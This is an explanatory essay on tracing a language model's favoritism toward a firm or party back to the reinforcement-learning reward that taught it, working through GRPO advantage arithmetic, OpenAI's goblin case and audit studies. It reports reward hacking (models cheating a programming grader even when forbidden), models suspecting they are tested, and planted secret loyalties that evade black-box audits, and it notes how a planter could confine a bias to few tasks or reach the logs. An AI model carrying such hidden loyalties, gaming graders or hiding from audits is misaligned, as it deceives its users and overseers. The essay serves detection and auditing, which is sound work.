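# Tracing a Model's Favoritism to the Reward Signal That Taught It

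## How a reward signal can teach a model to favor someone

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a large part of the internet. This stage uses by far the most text. Later stages turn the model into an assistant. In some, it learns to imitate written examples of good answers. In others, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a score called the reward, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

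Favoritism here means a model's systematic tendency to treat one party (a company, country, person or product) better than comparable ones. A model might recommend one firm's software when a rival's would do equally well, or judge one government's record more leniently than another's. If someone wrote that preference into the training examples, an investigator might be able to find it there. Reinforcement learning can also teach favoritism. If the scoring system gives slightly higher marks to answers that speak well of a certain firm, the model can drift toward speaking well of it over many updates, even though no training document recommends the firm.

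Little of the evidence on this concerns politics or commerce. Researchers who used the scoring system to plant a preference mostly chose harmless stand-ins, such as animals and nonsense words. OpenAI traced frequent mentions of goblins to a reward, but those were a quirk of style. The reward is calculated the same way whether it favors goblins or a government, but it is much less certain that the resulting preference spreads through a model's behavior in the same way.

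People study this problem partly because they worry about sabotage. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes a paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty (or hidden loyalty) as a model's undisclosed and deliberately caused orientation toward advancing the interests of a specific actor, called the principal. Intent and concealment are facts about people, so analyzing rewards alone cannot establish them, and a careless scoring system could produce the same outward favoritism by accident. Still, an investigator who traces the favoritism to the scoring system has something to repair and a short list of people who could have altered it. A filter that looks for suspicious training documents would find nothing in such a case.

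The agenda also sorts loyalties by how narrow their trigger is and how far the model chooses its own actions for the principal. A bonus for naming a firm would most directly produce a habit of naming it, which is much cruder than a loyalty in which the model works out for itself how to serve the firm.

### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method that most of the work below uses. GRPO repeats the following steps.

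1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several answers to each prompt. One complete answer is a rollout, or episode. For a model that uses tools, the rollout includes the whole sequence of actions.
3. A grader gives each rollout a reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which has learned from preference judgments to give an output a numerical score.
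4. The program compares the rollouts for the same prompt and turns their rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than its comparison group.
5. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less so.
6. The changed policy writes the rollouts for the next batch.

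An environment consists of prompts, tools, rules and a grader, and a large training run mixes many environments. GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty can slow the growth of a preference, but it does not change which answers the grader scores highly.

In *DeepSeekMath*, the policy generated 64 answers per question, drawing on a set of about 144,000 questions. In one pass through the set, the policy would generate about 9.2 million answers.

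Supervised training looks quite different to an investigator, because the developer collects prompts with finished answers and trains the model to reproduce them. *DeepSeekMath* describes both supervised training and GRPO with one expression. Each piece of text contributes a change to the model's parameters that would make that text more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised training the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the current policy generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be large, small or negative.

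The supervised set for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, holds about 2.27 million examples. The developers filtered candidates by content, removing, for instance, examples that mention other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Anyone worried about favoritism toward a firm could search the same files for the firm's name. The reinforcement-learning stage instead started from roughly 100,000 prompts, and programs and a language-model judge scored the answers. An investigator can search those prompts too, but the policy generated the answers during training, and a judge's preference might not appear in any prompt.

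### Why rewards complicate attribution

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each piece of training data contributed to a behavior of the trained model. The cleanest definition imagines an experiment: remove one item, repeat the rest of the training, and see what changes. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, write this for reinforcement learning as

$$\text{influence}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

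Here $\theta$ is the parameters of the finished model, $\theta_{-z}$ is the parameters it would have had without item $z$, and $f$ is whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as how often the model recommends firm X. Retraining without $z$ must include the new rollouts that the altered policy would have generated. Repeating this for millions of rollouts is infeasible, so practical methods estimate the result.

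Rewards make the estimate harder to interpret, partly because the policy wrote the text. If a rollout in the log praises firm X, the policy was already praising it sometimes before that rollout earned anything, so the rollout may be as much a symptom of earlier training as a cause of what came later. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the policy already produces, so if the policy never names the firm, the grader has nothing to reward. To teach a small model a nonsense word through rewards, Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, first gave it a short supervised warm-up on ten examples to start the association.

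The model learns the preference from differences between scores. If an answer that praises firm X earns a reward of 0.90 and comparable answers earn the same, the update doesn't teach the model to favor the firm. If the comparable answers earn 0.70, it does, partly by making answers that never mention the firm less likely.

Each update also changes the data that later updates train on. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency between data and model, and it could feed favoritism. If the policy names firm X in 2 percent of its answers and writes eight answers to each prompt, about 15 percent of the groups of eight will contain both an answer that names the firm and one that does not. Only those groups allow a comparison between naming the firm and leaving it out. Once the rate of naming reaches 10 percent, 57 percent of the groups do. An early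 rollout that raised the rate therefore contributes to all the later comparisons it made possible.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in real training. Hu and colleagues warn that the error from ignoring it may compound exponentially from round to round. Liu and colleagues derive a much milder bound, with the relative error growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the learning rate is small and shrinks over time. They also compared influence estimates with actual retraining on two simulated robots. For one robot, the correlation was 0.192 when the estimates included the effect on later data and 0.191 when they left it out. For the other, it was 0.218 either way. These results are encouraging, but the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds, and one would expect the effect to show when a behavior starts rare and spreads over hundreds of rounds.

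### The advantage formula, worked through

For a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, GRPO computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the typical distance of a reward from that mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the population version of the standard deviation (divide the squared distances by $G$, then take the root), and so does the example here.

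In a hypothetical example, a grader scores four answers to a request for product advice. Based on quality alone, the scores are 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.60. The mean is 0.65 and every score is 0.05 from it, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In a second case, the grader adds 0.20 to the scores of answers 2 and 4 because they name firm X.

| Answer | Quality score | Advantage on quality alone | Names firm X | Score with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
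|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | +1 | no | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70 | +1 | yes | 0.90 | +1.34 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −1 | no | 0.60 | −1.34 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −1 | yes | 0.80 | +0.45 |

Answer 1 is as good as before and has the same score of 0.70, but the update now discourages it because the bonus raised the group's mean to 0.75. The update also encourages Answer 4, a weak answer that names firm X. On average, the two answers that name firm X are now 1.79 above the two that don't, where before there was no gap. The gap between good and weak answers has shrunk from 2 to 0.89. An investigator who looked only at the rollouts that mention firm X would miss the effect on the other two answers.

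GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage. The update therefore encourages all of answer 2, including its greeting and punctuation. The firm's name stands out only over many groups, because it keeps appearing in encouraged answers, while greetings and punctuation appear in both encouraged and discouraged ones.

A small bonus can affect training as much as a large one. Suppose four answers are equally good and two of them receive a bonus $b$. The mean reward rises by $b/2$, which leaves every answer $b/2$ from the mean, so the standard deviation is also $b/2$. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation cancels $b$, and the advantages are +1 and −1 whether $b$ is 0.01 or 1. A bias that looks like rounding error in a table of rewards therefore gives these answers the same push as an obvious one.

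This depends on the tie. If the bonus of 0.01 goes to answers 2 and 4 in the first example, where quality varies, the advantages are about +0.90, +1.09, −1.09 and −0.90, which still mostly track quality. So a slight bias acts mainly as a tie-breaker. Ties are common when the grader only marks answers right or wrong. Working from measured solve rates on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44 percent of groups of eight answers have identical rewards. Such a group normally has no effect on the policy, and *Olmo 3* removes it from training. If the grader also gave a small bonus for naming a firm, any of these groups in which only some answers name it would pass the filter, and the bonus would be the only difference in reward for the model to learn from. Mathematics answers seldom name firms. The problem seems more likely in coding tasks, where every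 solution may pass the tests while the choice of cloud provider varies, but this is an extrapolation from the formula and no one has measured it there.

How rarely the model names the firm also affects the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, notes that a group split seven to one gets inflated advantages. If one answer in eight names the firm and the eight are otherwise equal, that answer's advantage is +2.65, while the other seven get −0.38 each. But according to Bay and Yearick's analysis of two-valued rewards, the update from the whole group is smaller than for an even split, with a multiplier of 0.33 rather than 0.50.

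Much of this depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which not every developer does. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that the division gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same reward, and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found training more stable without the division when rewards lie close together. *Olmo 3* dropped the division, as did *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large model that DeepSeek released. Without it, bonuses of 0.01 and 1 on tied answers give advantages of ±0.005 and ±0.5, so the smaller bonus has a much smaller effect. The reversal in the table still occurs, with answer 1 at −0.05 and answer 4 at +0.05 after subtracting only the mean.

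Smaller details of the code also change the numbers. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation (divide by $G-1$) and adds a small constant to the denominator. Without the constant, the sample standard deviation would change the last column of the table to −0.39, +1.16, −1.16 and +0.39. A constant that is large relative to the bonus would weaken a tiny bias. An investigator who recomputes advantages from logged rewards therefore needs the code that ran, or at least its settings.

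### Levels at which a source can be named

"The reward caused it" can mean several things, and each calls for different records.

| Level | Example of a finding | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The judge model scores an answer higher when it names firm X | The exact version of the grader, still able to run, with its instructions and scoring criteria |
| Reward component | The citation score favors the firm and the correctness score does not | Every component's value for every rollout before addition, and the weights |
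| Environment or prompt set | The preference comes from the shopping tasks | A label on each rollout for its environment and prompt, and the rules and tools in force at the time |
| Training step | Favoritism rose between steps 400 and 450 | Closely spaced checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and a list of what each step trained on |
| Episode | These particular rollouts pushed the policy toward the firm | The full text, reward and advantage of each rollout and of the others in its group |
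| Token | The sentence of praise carried the push, and the rest of the answer did not | The token sequence with its probabilities, and a checkpoint from which to recompute the update |

These findings are compatible, because a biased judge can influence a model through a few thousand episodes in one environment during one stretch of training.

A reward component is one of several scores that the program adds to get the total reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, combines a judge's score on a list of criteria with separate rewards for format, citation quality and tool use. A log that keeps only the total can hide which components produced it. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of three answers that each total 1, where two earned the point on one component and the third earned it on another. GRPO treats the three answers as tied. If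 the first component were correctness and the other a bonus for naming a firm, the bonus would have cancelled the training signal for correctness, and the totals would show no sign of favoritism.

Their remedy is to standardize each component within the group before adding them up. This has a drawback for tracing. Because of the cancellation described above, standardizing removes a component's size, so a separate firm-X component worth 0.01 would weigh as much as one worth 1 unless the developer gave it a small weight. If the bias is inside a single judge's score, there are no components to separate.

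The grader and the environment can be hard to separate. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a reward model that scores each prompt's answers by criteria written for that prompt. The criteria for a few hundred prompts could then be biased even if the reward model was not. The same project merged training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one stage, so without a label on each rollout, nobody could tell afterwards which part of the training had rewarded which behavior.

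Records of single episodes are the most likely to be missing. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, one record holds the situation the policy faced, the action it took, the reward, the probability it gave that action, an estimate of the situation's value, and the advantage. Nautiyal's training logs kept hashes of the text, which can confirm a match but can't be turned back into words, so to analyze individual rollouts Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint and study those instead. Nautiyal also shows why a record for each step can't replace one for each episode. If the log keeps one combined update per step, every rollout in the step gets the same score, whether or not it contained the behavior.

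The log should also include the groups that the program discards. When training drops every group with equal rewards, the remaining rollouts are a selected sample, and comparing rewards within that sample can mislead about how the grader treats answers in general. Storing the text of millions of rollouts takes a lot of space, but storing just the rewards, labeled by prompt and environment, takes very little. These records are enough for a first comparison if there is also a way to mark which answers favored the suspected party.

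## Finding which reward favors a known party

Suppose users complain that a model keeps recommending firm X, and the developer still has the rewards from training. An investigator can measure the preference and find out when it appeared and which users or conditions it clusters in. The investigator can then compare the rewards of rollouts that name the firm with those of rollouts for the same task that don't. Only this comparison can point to a particular reward, but a large run mixes many tasks and rewards, so it helps to know which ones to check first.

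OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest public example of tracing a model's behavior to a reward. The company found that a reward meant to encourage a playful personality had led its models to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. This behavior doesn't favor any party, so the case is better evidence about the tracing method than about favoritism.

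### Measuring the preference

OpenAI could start by counting words, because the word "goblin" is nearly always out of place in an answer about spreadsheets. But a model may have good reasons to recommend a firm, so counting mentions of the firm isn't enough. The investigator needs a comparison that holds those reasons fixed.

An entity swap does this by changing only the named party in a text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used sentences that already settle the right answer. If a sentence reports that X's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, the right label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden or Algeria. For party $e$ in sentence $j$, they compute

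$$s(e,j) = \sum_l w_l \, P(l \mid j, e), \qquad \delta(e,j) = \frac{s(e,j) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $P(l \mid j, e)$ is the probability the model gives label $l$, and $w_l$ is positive for favorable labels and negative for unfavorable ones. The mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ are computed over all the parties tried in that sentence. If firm X gets $s = 0.40$ in a sentence where firms average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its $\delta$ is +2. Averaging $\delta$ over about 1,000 sentences per task gives the party's bias score.

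Comparing the known party with many others keeps the result from depending on one unrepresentative rival. Across 1,200 companies and 16 models with downloadable weights, Google scored +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 and the Venezuelan state oil company PDVSA −0.59. These scores came from classification tasks, though, and a model that labels sentences evenly might still favor some companies when it writes recommendations.

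In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) studied open-ended answers and kept real names and events. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and language-model judges scored how favorable each answer was. Because some scandals are worse than others and some models are more favorable to every company, the analysis gives each story and each model its own baseline. It then measures how much extra favor a company's models show toward their own company, on a scale from −1 to 1. This was 0.148 for xAI, 0.082 for DeepSeek, 0.047 for Anthropic and 0.036 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

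Whether a model appears to favor its maker can depend on the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) swapped the company tagged in a post and asked models how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Tagging OpenAI did not change the estimates from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Finke and Casper did measure a small effect for OpenAI's models, but the results are compatible because forecasting a technology and discussing a scandal are different tasks. "The model favors its maker" is therefore too vague to trace. The investigator has to pick a behavior, such as recommending firm X to small businesses, and keep the test the same from then on.

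### Dating the change

An investigator can run a fixed test on every saved checkpoint and past release to look for the point where the preference rises. OpenAI worked from live traffic instead. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, the company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to have them included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led it to investigate and find the cause.

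Live traffic shows what users actually receive, but users change too, so a popular fantasy game could raise the count with no change in the model. OpenAI also thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so the first release in which someone notices a preference gives only the latest date it could have begun.

A preference can also predate the reward that made it a problem. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion without new evidence, across 741 checkpoints of 30 openly documented models. They wrote the model's first answer themselves so that every checkpoint was given the same conversation. In most of the models, sycophancy was already present before post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, one measure of sycophancy rose from 0.24 to 0.59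 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions.

But post-training mostly determined which questions a released model gave way on under pressure. For one version of Tülu-3 8B, Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions from other checkpoints. Predictions from the model's own preference-training checkpoint removed 85 percent of the error that remained after accounting for how the model answers without pressure. Predictions from a sibling model, trained from the same base by a different route, removed 19 percent.

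Favoritism toward a firm might develop in the same way, though Huang and Cai did not study it. A pretrained model could favor a famous firm in every kind of prompt, and a reward could then strengthen that favoritism in shopping advice while other training weakened it elsewhere. The average across all prompts would barely change, so the investigator should plot each kind of prompt separately. A high score in the finished model is only weak evidence that a reward caused the favoritism, because Elbouanani and colleagues found the same broad preferences in base models, and instruction training slightly weakened them. A rise in the score between two reinforcement-learning checkpoints gives much more reason to suspect the reward.

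### Finding where it clusters

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and each personality came with its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for an enthusiastic, playful mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses and contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

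$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have appeared more evenly across responses, so it began to suspect the training that taught the model to follow personality instructions.

I would be misleading to treat a ratio of 78 as the effect of a reward.

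The Nerdy prompt encourages whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games. Sending the same questions to one checkpoint with and without the prompt would remove the difference between users. Repeating the test on an older checkpoint would then show how much of the gap came from the prompt's wording and how much training had added.

A preference that is spread evenly across users can also help locate its source. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that recommendations for hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes leaned toward American entities across different kinds of users. An investigator would have little reason to start with a reward for one personality, and would look first at pretraining data or at rewards that apply everywhere.

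People without access to the traffic or the training records can easily test for the wrong behavior. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five GPT models without such access. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked an open question about fantasy and adventure ten times each, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned a goblin once, and the three later models never did. The post took this as evidence against an explanation based on human-feedback training. But the habit appeared in metaphors, which one-word answers leave no room for, and ten answers without a goblin are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent.

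### Comparing rewards within a task

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it consistently scored the outputs with those words higher.

OpenAI calls the difference "uplift" and gives no formula. The simplest version, for reward component $k$ and task $t$, is

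$$U_k(t) = \bar{r}_k(t, \text{named}) - \bar{r}_k(t, \text{not named})$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the mean score from that component over the rollouts of each kind. The investigator averages $U_k(t)$ over all tasks that have both kinds of rollout. If the total reward is a weighted sum of components, the uplift of the total is the same weighted sum of their uplifts, so multiplying each component's uplift by its weight shows how much it contributes.

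In a hypothetical example, the total reward is the sum of a usefulness score and a tone score, weighted equally, and only the tone score is biased toward firm X. The policy writes four answers to each of two tasks. The first task asks for a product recommendation, and its answers often mention firm X and get high scores. The second is a hard tax question, and its answers seldom mention firm X and get low scores.

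| Task | Answers naming X | Component | Mean, named | Mean, not named | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product advice | 3 of 4 | Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Product advice | 3 of 4 | Tone | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Tax question | 1 of 4 | Usefulness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tax question | 1 of 4 | Tone | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Both, pooled | 4 of 8 | Usefulness | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Both, pooled | 4 of 8 | Tone | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |

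The correct uplifts, measured within each task, are zero for usefulness and +0.10 for tone. Pooling the tasks gives usefulness an uplift of +0.20, so it appears to favor firm X more than tone does, but only because three of the four answers that name firm X come from the easier task.

Uplift also has a fairly direct connection to what training does. In a simplified model where each update reweights whole answers according to their rewards, the share $p$ of answers that name the firm changes at a speed proportional to

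$$p(1-p)\,U$$

where $U$ is the uplift of the total reward. When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the *proportional* growth of the habit depends almost entirely on $U$. A rare word with a steady uplift therefore grows a little like money at compound interest. Real training departs from this because updates to one answer also change others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

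### What else could produce an uplift

Answers to the same task can still differ in quality. If firm X sells the best accounting software for a small bakery, an unbiased grader should give higher scores to answers that recommend it. Answers that name any product may also be more useful than vague ones. The investigator can check whether specificity explains the higher scores by computing the uplift for comparable rivals. If naming firm Y raises the score as much as naming firm X, the grader is rewarding specific advice and not favoring either firm over the other.

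Length causes similar trouble, since an answer that discusses a named product tends to be longer and many graders score longer answers higher. Rollouts may even answer different questions. Asked how to move files to a new laptop, one may explain cloud storage and name firm X, while another explains how to use a cable. A regression can adjust for some of this:

$$r_i = \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta N_i + \gamma q_i + \lambda \ell_i + \varepsilon_i$$

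Here $r_i$ is one component's score for answer $i$, $\alpha_{t(i)}$ is a baseline for the answer's task, $N_i$ is 1 if the answer names the firm and 0 otherwise, $q_i$ is a separate measure of quality, $\ell_i$ is length and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ is the uplift from naming the firm among answers of similar quality and length. If $q_i$ comes from a judge with the same bias, adjusting for it will hide the favoritism.

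The goblin case has its own confound. The personality reward was supposed to score playful answers higher, and playful answers probably contain more goblins. The reward could therefore have shown a positive uplift for goblins without favoring the goblins themselves. Training would spread goblins either way, but the fix would differ. If the grader can still run, rescoring the same answer with the goblin replaced by another metaphor would help show whether the reward favors goblins or only playfulness.

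### How the habit spread to other conditions

The personality reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions over training with and without the prompt and found that they grew by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

A habit can grow by the same factor with and without the prompt and still be far more common with it. For example, mentions might triple from 2 to 6 percent of answers with the prompt, where the reward applied, and from 0.03 to 0.09 percent without it. An investigator who looked only at percentage points could miss that the habit had also spread outside the rewarded condition.

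In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when such habits spread. They used supervised examples to train small models to mention goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested the models under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under the others. When the training prompt described a playful mentor, the habit spread much less, and the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others.

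Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a prompt moves the model's internal activity from its default state. Across four behaviors, prompts closer to the default led to wider spread, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. Earlier training also mattered. When they first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt and then again under another prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. A developer who trains in many stages therefore can't assume that a reward confined to one product's prompt will affect only that product.

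They also tested whether behavior learned from rewards spreads to other prompts, using GRPO on programming problems with a grader the model could cheat. After training under a "programmer" prompt, the model cheated in 49.8 percent of answers under that prompt and in 53.6 percent under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. Cheating earned the maximum reward, so the incentive was stronger than a slight preference for a firm would normally provide.

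The goblin tic also spread through supervised training. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward encourages a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and later supervised training reuses those outputs as examples. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

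OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

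A model's reward log might not show the biased reward that caused its favoritism. That reward may have trained an earlier model, whose outputs then entered the new model's supervised data. To trace the favoritism, an investigator would need to know which model wrote each supervised example and which rewards had trained that model.

### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's comparison identified one reward component. The company did not report tracing the behavior to individual episodes, and it did not need to do so to decide what to remove. The clustering in Nerdy responses and the uplift come from different records but point to the same part of training, which makes a coincidence less likely.

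The personality reward had a positive uplift in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, but that figure doesn't show how large the uplifts were, and OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets were independent and positive and negative uplifts were equally likely, 16 or more of the 21 would be positive about 1.3 percent of the time. If OpenAI had searched ten unbiased rewards with no prior suspicion, the chance that at least one would reach that count would be about 13 percent. But the clustering had already given OpenAI a reason to suspect this reward, and the same percentage across more datasets would be much stronger evidence.

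The drop in goblin mentions after mid-March doesn't test the reward's effect either, because retiring the personality removed the prompt under which most of them appeared. If the affected users had then seen goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent even if the model's parameters hadn't changed. OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the reward. It also removed the reward and filtered the data together, so a later decline in goblin mentions would not show which change was responsible.

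### Political and commercial preferences

A preference for a firm or a government would be harder to trace, partly because it may rarely come up. Suppose scores within a task have a standard deviation of 0.10, and one answer in a group of eight names the firm. The uplift from one such group has a standard error of about 0.107, so the investigator needs roughly 460 groups to tell an average uplift of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors. If the policy names the firm in one answer in a thousand, about 0.8 percent of groups contain both an answer that names the firm and one that doesn't. Finding 460 of them would take about 57,000 groups, or 460,000 rollouts. A large developer may have that many rollouts in total, but perhaps not in the one environment that has the bias.

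Favoritism also can't be found by counting an odd word, because firm names, like the frogs in OpenAI's search, mostly appear for good reasons. It may lie in the order of a list, a softened criticism or the omission of a rival, and someone has to label responses for these signs before comparing rewards. A language model can do the labeling, but it may itself be biased. Finke and Casper checked their judges for partiality toward the judges' own makers and found none. This is reassuring for their study but is weak evidence about other judges and other parties.

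Finke and Casper measured the models' partiality, but their experiment can't determine its source. They suggest that companies may have trained it deliberately, that it may be a side effect of something like internal company text in the training data, or that the models may have developed it as a goal of their own. The developers could at least check whether any reward component scored answers favorable to the company higher than comparable answers about other companies.

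Concealment would make every step less reliable. At all four companies whose models showed an effect, the newest models were the least partial. Finke and Casper note that this could be real improvement, coincidence or models recognizing the test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models voiced some suspicion that they were being tested. Logged training rollouts avoid part of this problem because the investigator doesn't have to stage a new test, but whoever planted the bias may have had access to the logs too. That person could also confine the bonus to a few tasks. An uplift of 0.20 in 1 percent of tasks averages only 0.002 over the whole run, which would be easy to dismiss. The investigator should therefore compute uplifts separately for each environment, prompt type and training period before ruling out a component.

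## Searching the training record when the favored party is unknown

An investigator can't compute an uplift without knowing the favored party, because the calculation requires sorting rollouts by whether they name it. The party may be unknown because users have noticed only that the model's advice seems slanted, or because a developer wants to check a new model before anyone complains. The investigator then has to search for candidates, and the obvious place to start is the finished model.

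### Questioning the finished model

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on models deliberately made loyal to one politician. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The models learned to encourage users who wanted to take extreme action for the politician's benefit, and to behave like ordinary assistants the rest of the time. Some of the conversations showed the assistant refusing supporters of other politicians, which kept the loyalty narrow. In new conversations, all three models encouraged users who wanted to take extreme action for the chosen politician in about 70 percent of cases, and supporters of other politicians in at most 1 percent.

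The audits were black-box, meaning that they used only the model's inputs and outputs. There were five kinds of scripted probe:

- asking the model directly whom it served
- writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue
- doing the same with a supposedly private scratchpad
- dropping the chat format and having it complete a sentence about its loyalty
- letting it write the user's questions as well as its own answers

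Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model.

They repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge. At level 1 the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2 the auditor also knew that secret loyalties exist. Level 3 added the condition that activates the loyalty. Level 4 gave the politician's name instead of the condition, and level 5 gave both.

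At levels 1 to 3, the scripted probes detected nothing in 3,150 answers, including those from four variants trained on other mixes of data. Even knowing the activation condition didn't help. Once the auditor had the favored party's name, direct questions exposed the three main models in 10 to 17 percent of answers, and the other probes exposed them in 0 to 13 percent. Petri's scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for untrained ones until level 5. Even at level 5, the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits, compared with 40 percent for its loyal counterpart, because a weak model will help with many kinds of extreme requests.

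A confession is also hard to check. Models often invent hidden loyalties when pressed with leading questions. A language-model judge flagged 106 answers to the scripted probes as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 after comparing them with the loyalty they had trained. An investigator who doesn't know the favored party can't make this comparison.

An auditor could instead run the audit for every possible party and condition. With the right name and condition, the scripted probes succeeded in 18 percent of answers, compared with 4 to 8 percent when the auditor swapped in four other politicians. But 200 possible parties and 50 possible conditions make 10,000 combinations, which would require 200,000 conversations at 20 per combination. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A large developer may be able to afford it, but the search still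 fails if the right party or condition isn't on the list.

The Qwen results cast doubt on whether black-box audits can catch a secret loyalty, at least one this narrow. Earlier in the year, Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) had suggested that such audits probably could in today's models.

Favoritism that affects everyday decisions should be easier to find. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts without a list of suspected biases. A language model proposes attributes that might matter in a set of task inputs, such as job applications. The search then tests whether each attribute changes the audited model's decisions and whether that model's written reasoning mentions it. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found biases involving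 Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. It could presumably find a favored firm too, if the firm appeared in the task inputs.

### Monitoring the training data

Reading the training data worked much better on the planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on mixtures of the loyalty conversations and ordinary chats, with the loyalty conversations making up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data. These models still encouraged the user in 55 to 65 percent of the conversations that met the condition. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random conversations from each mixture from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were as training data.

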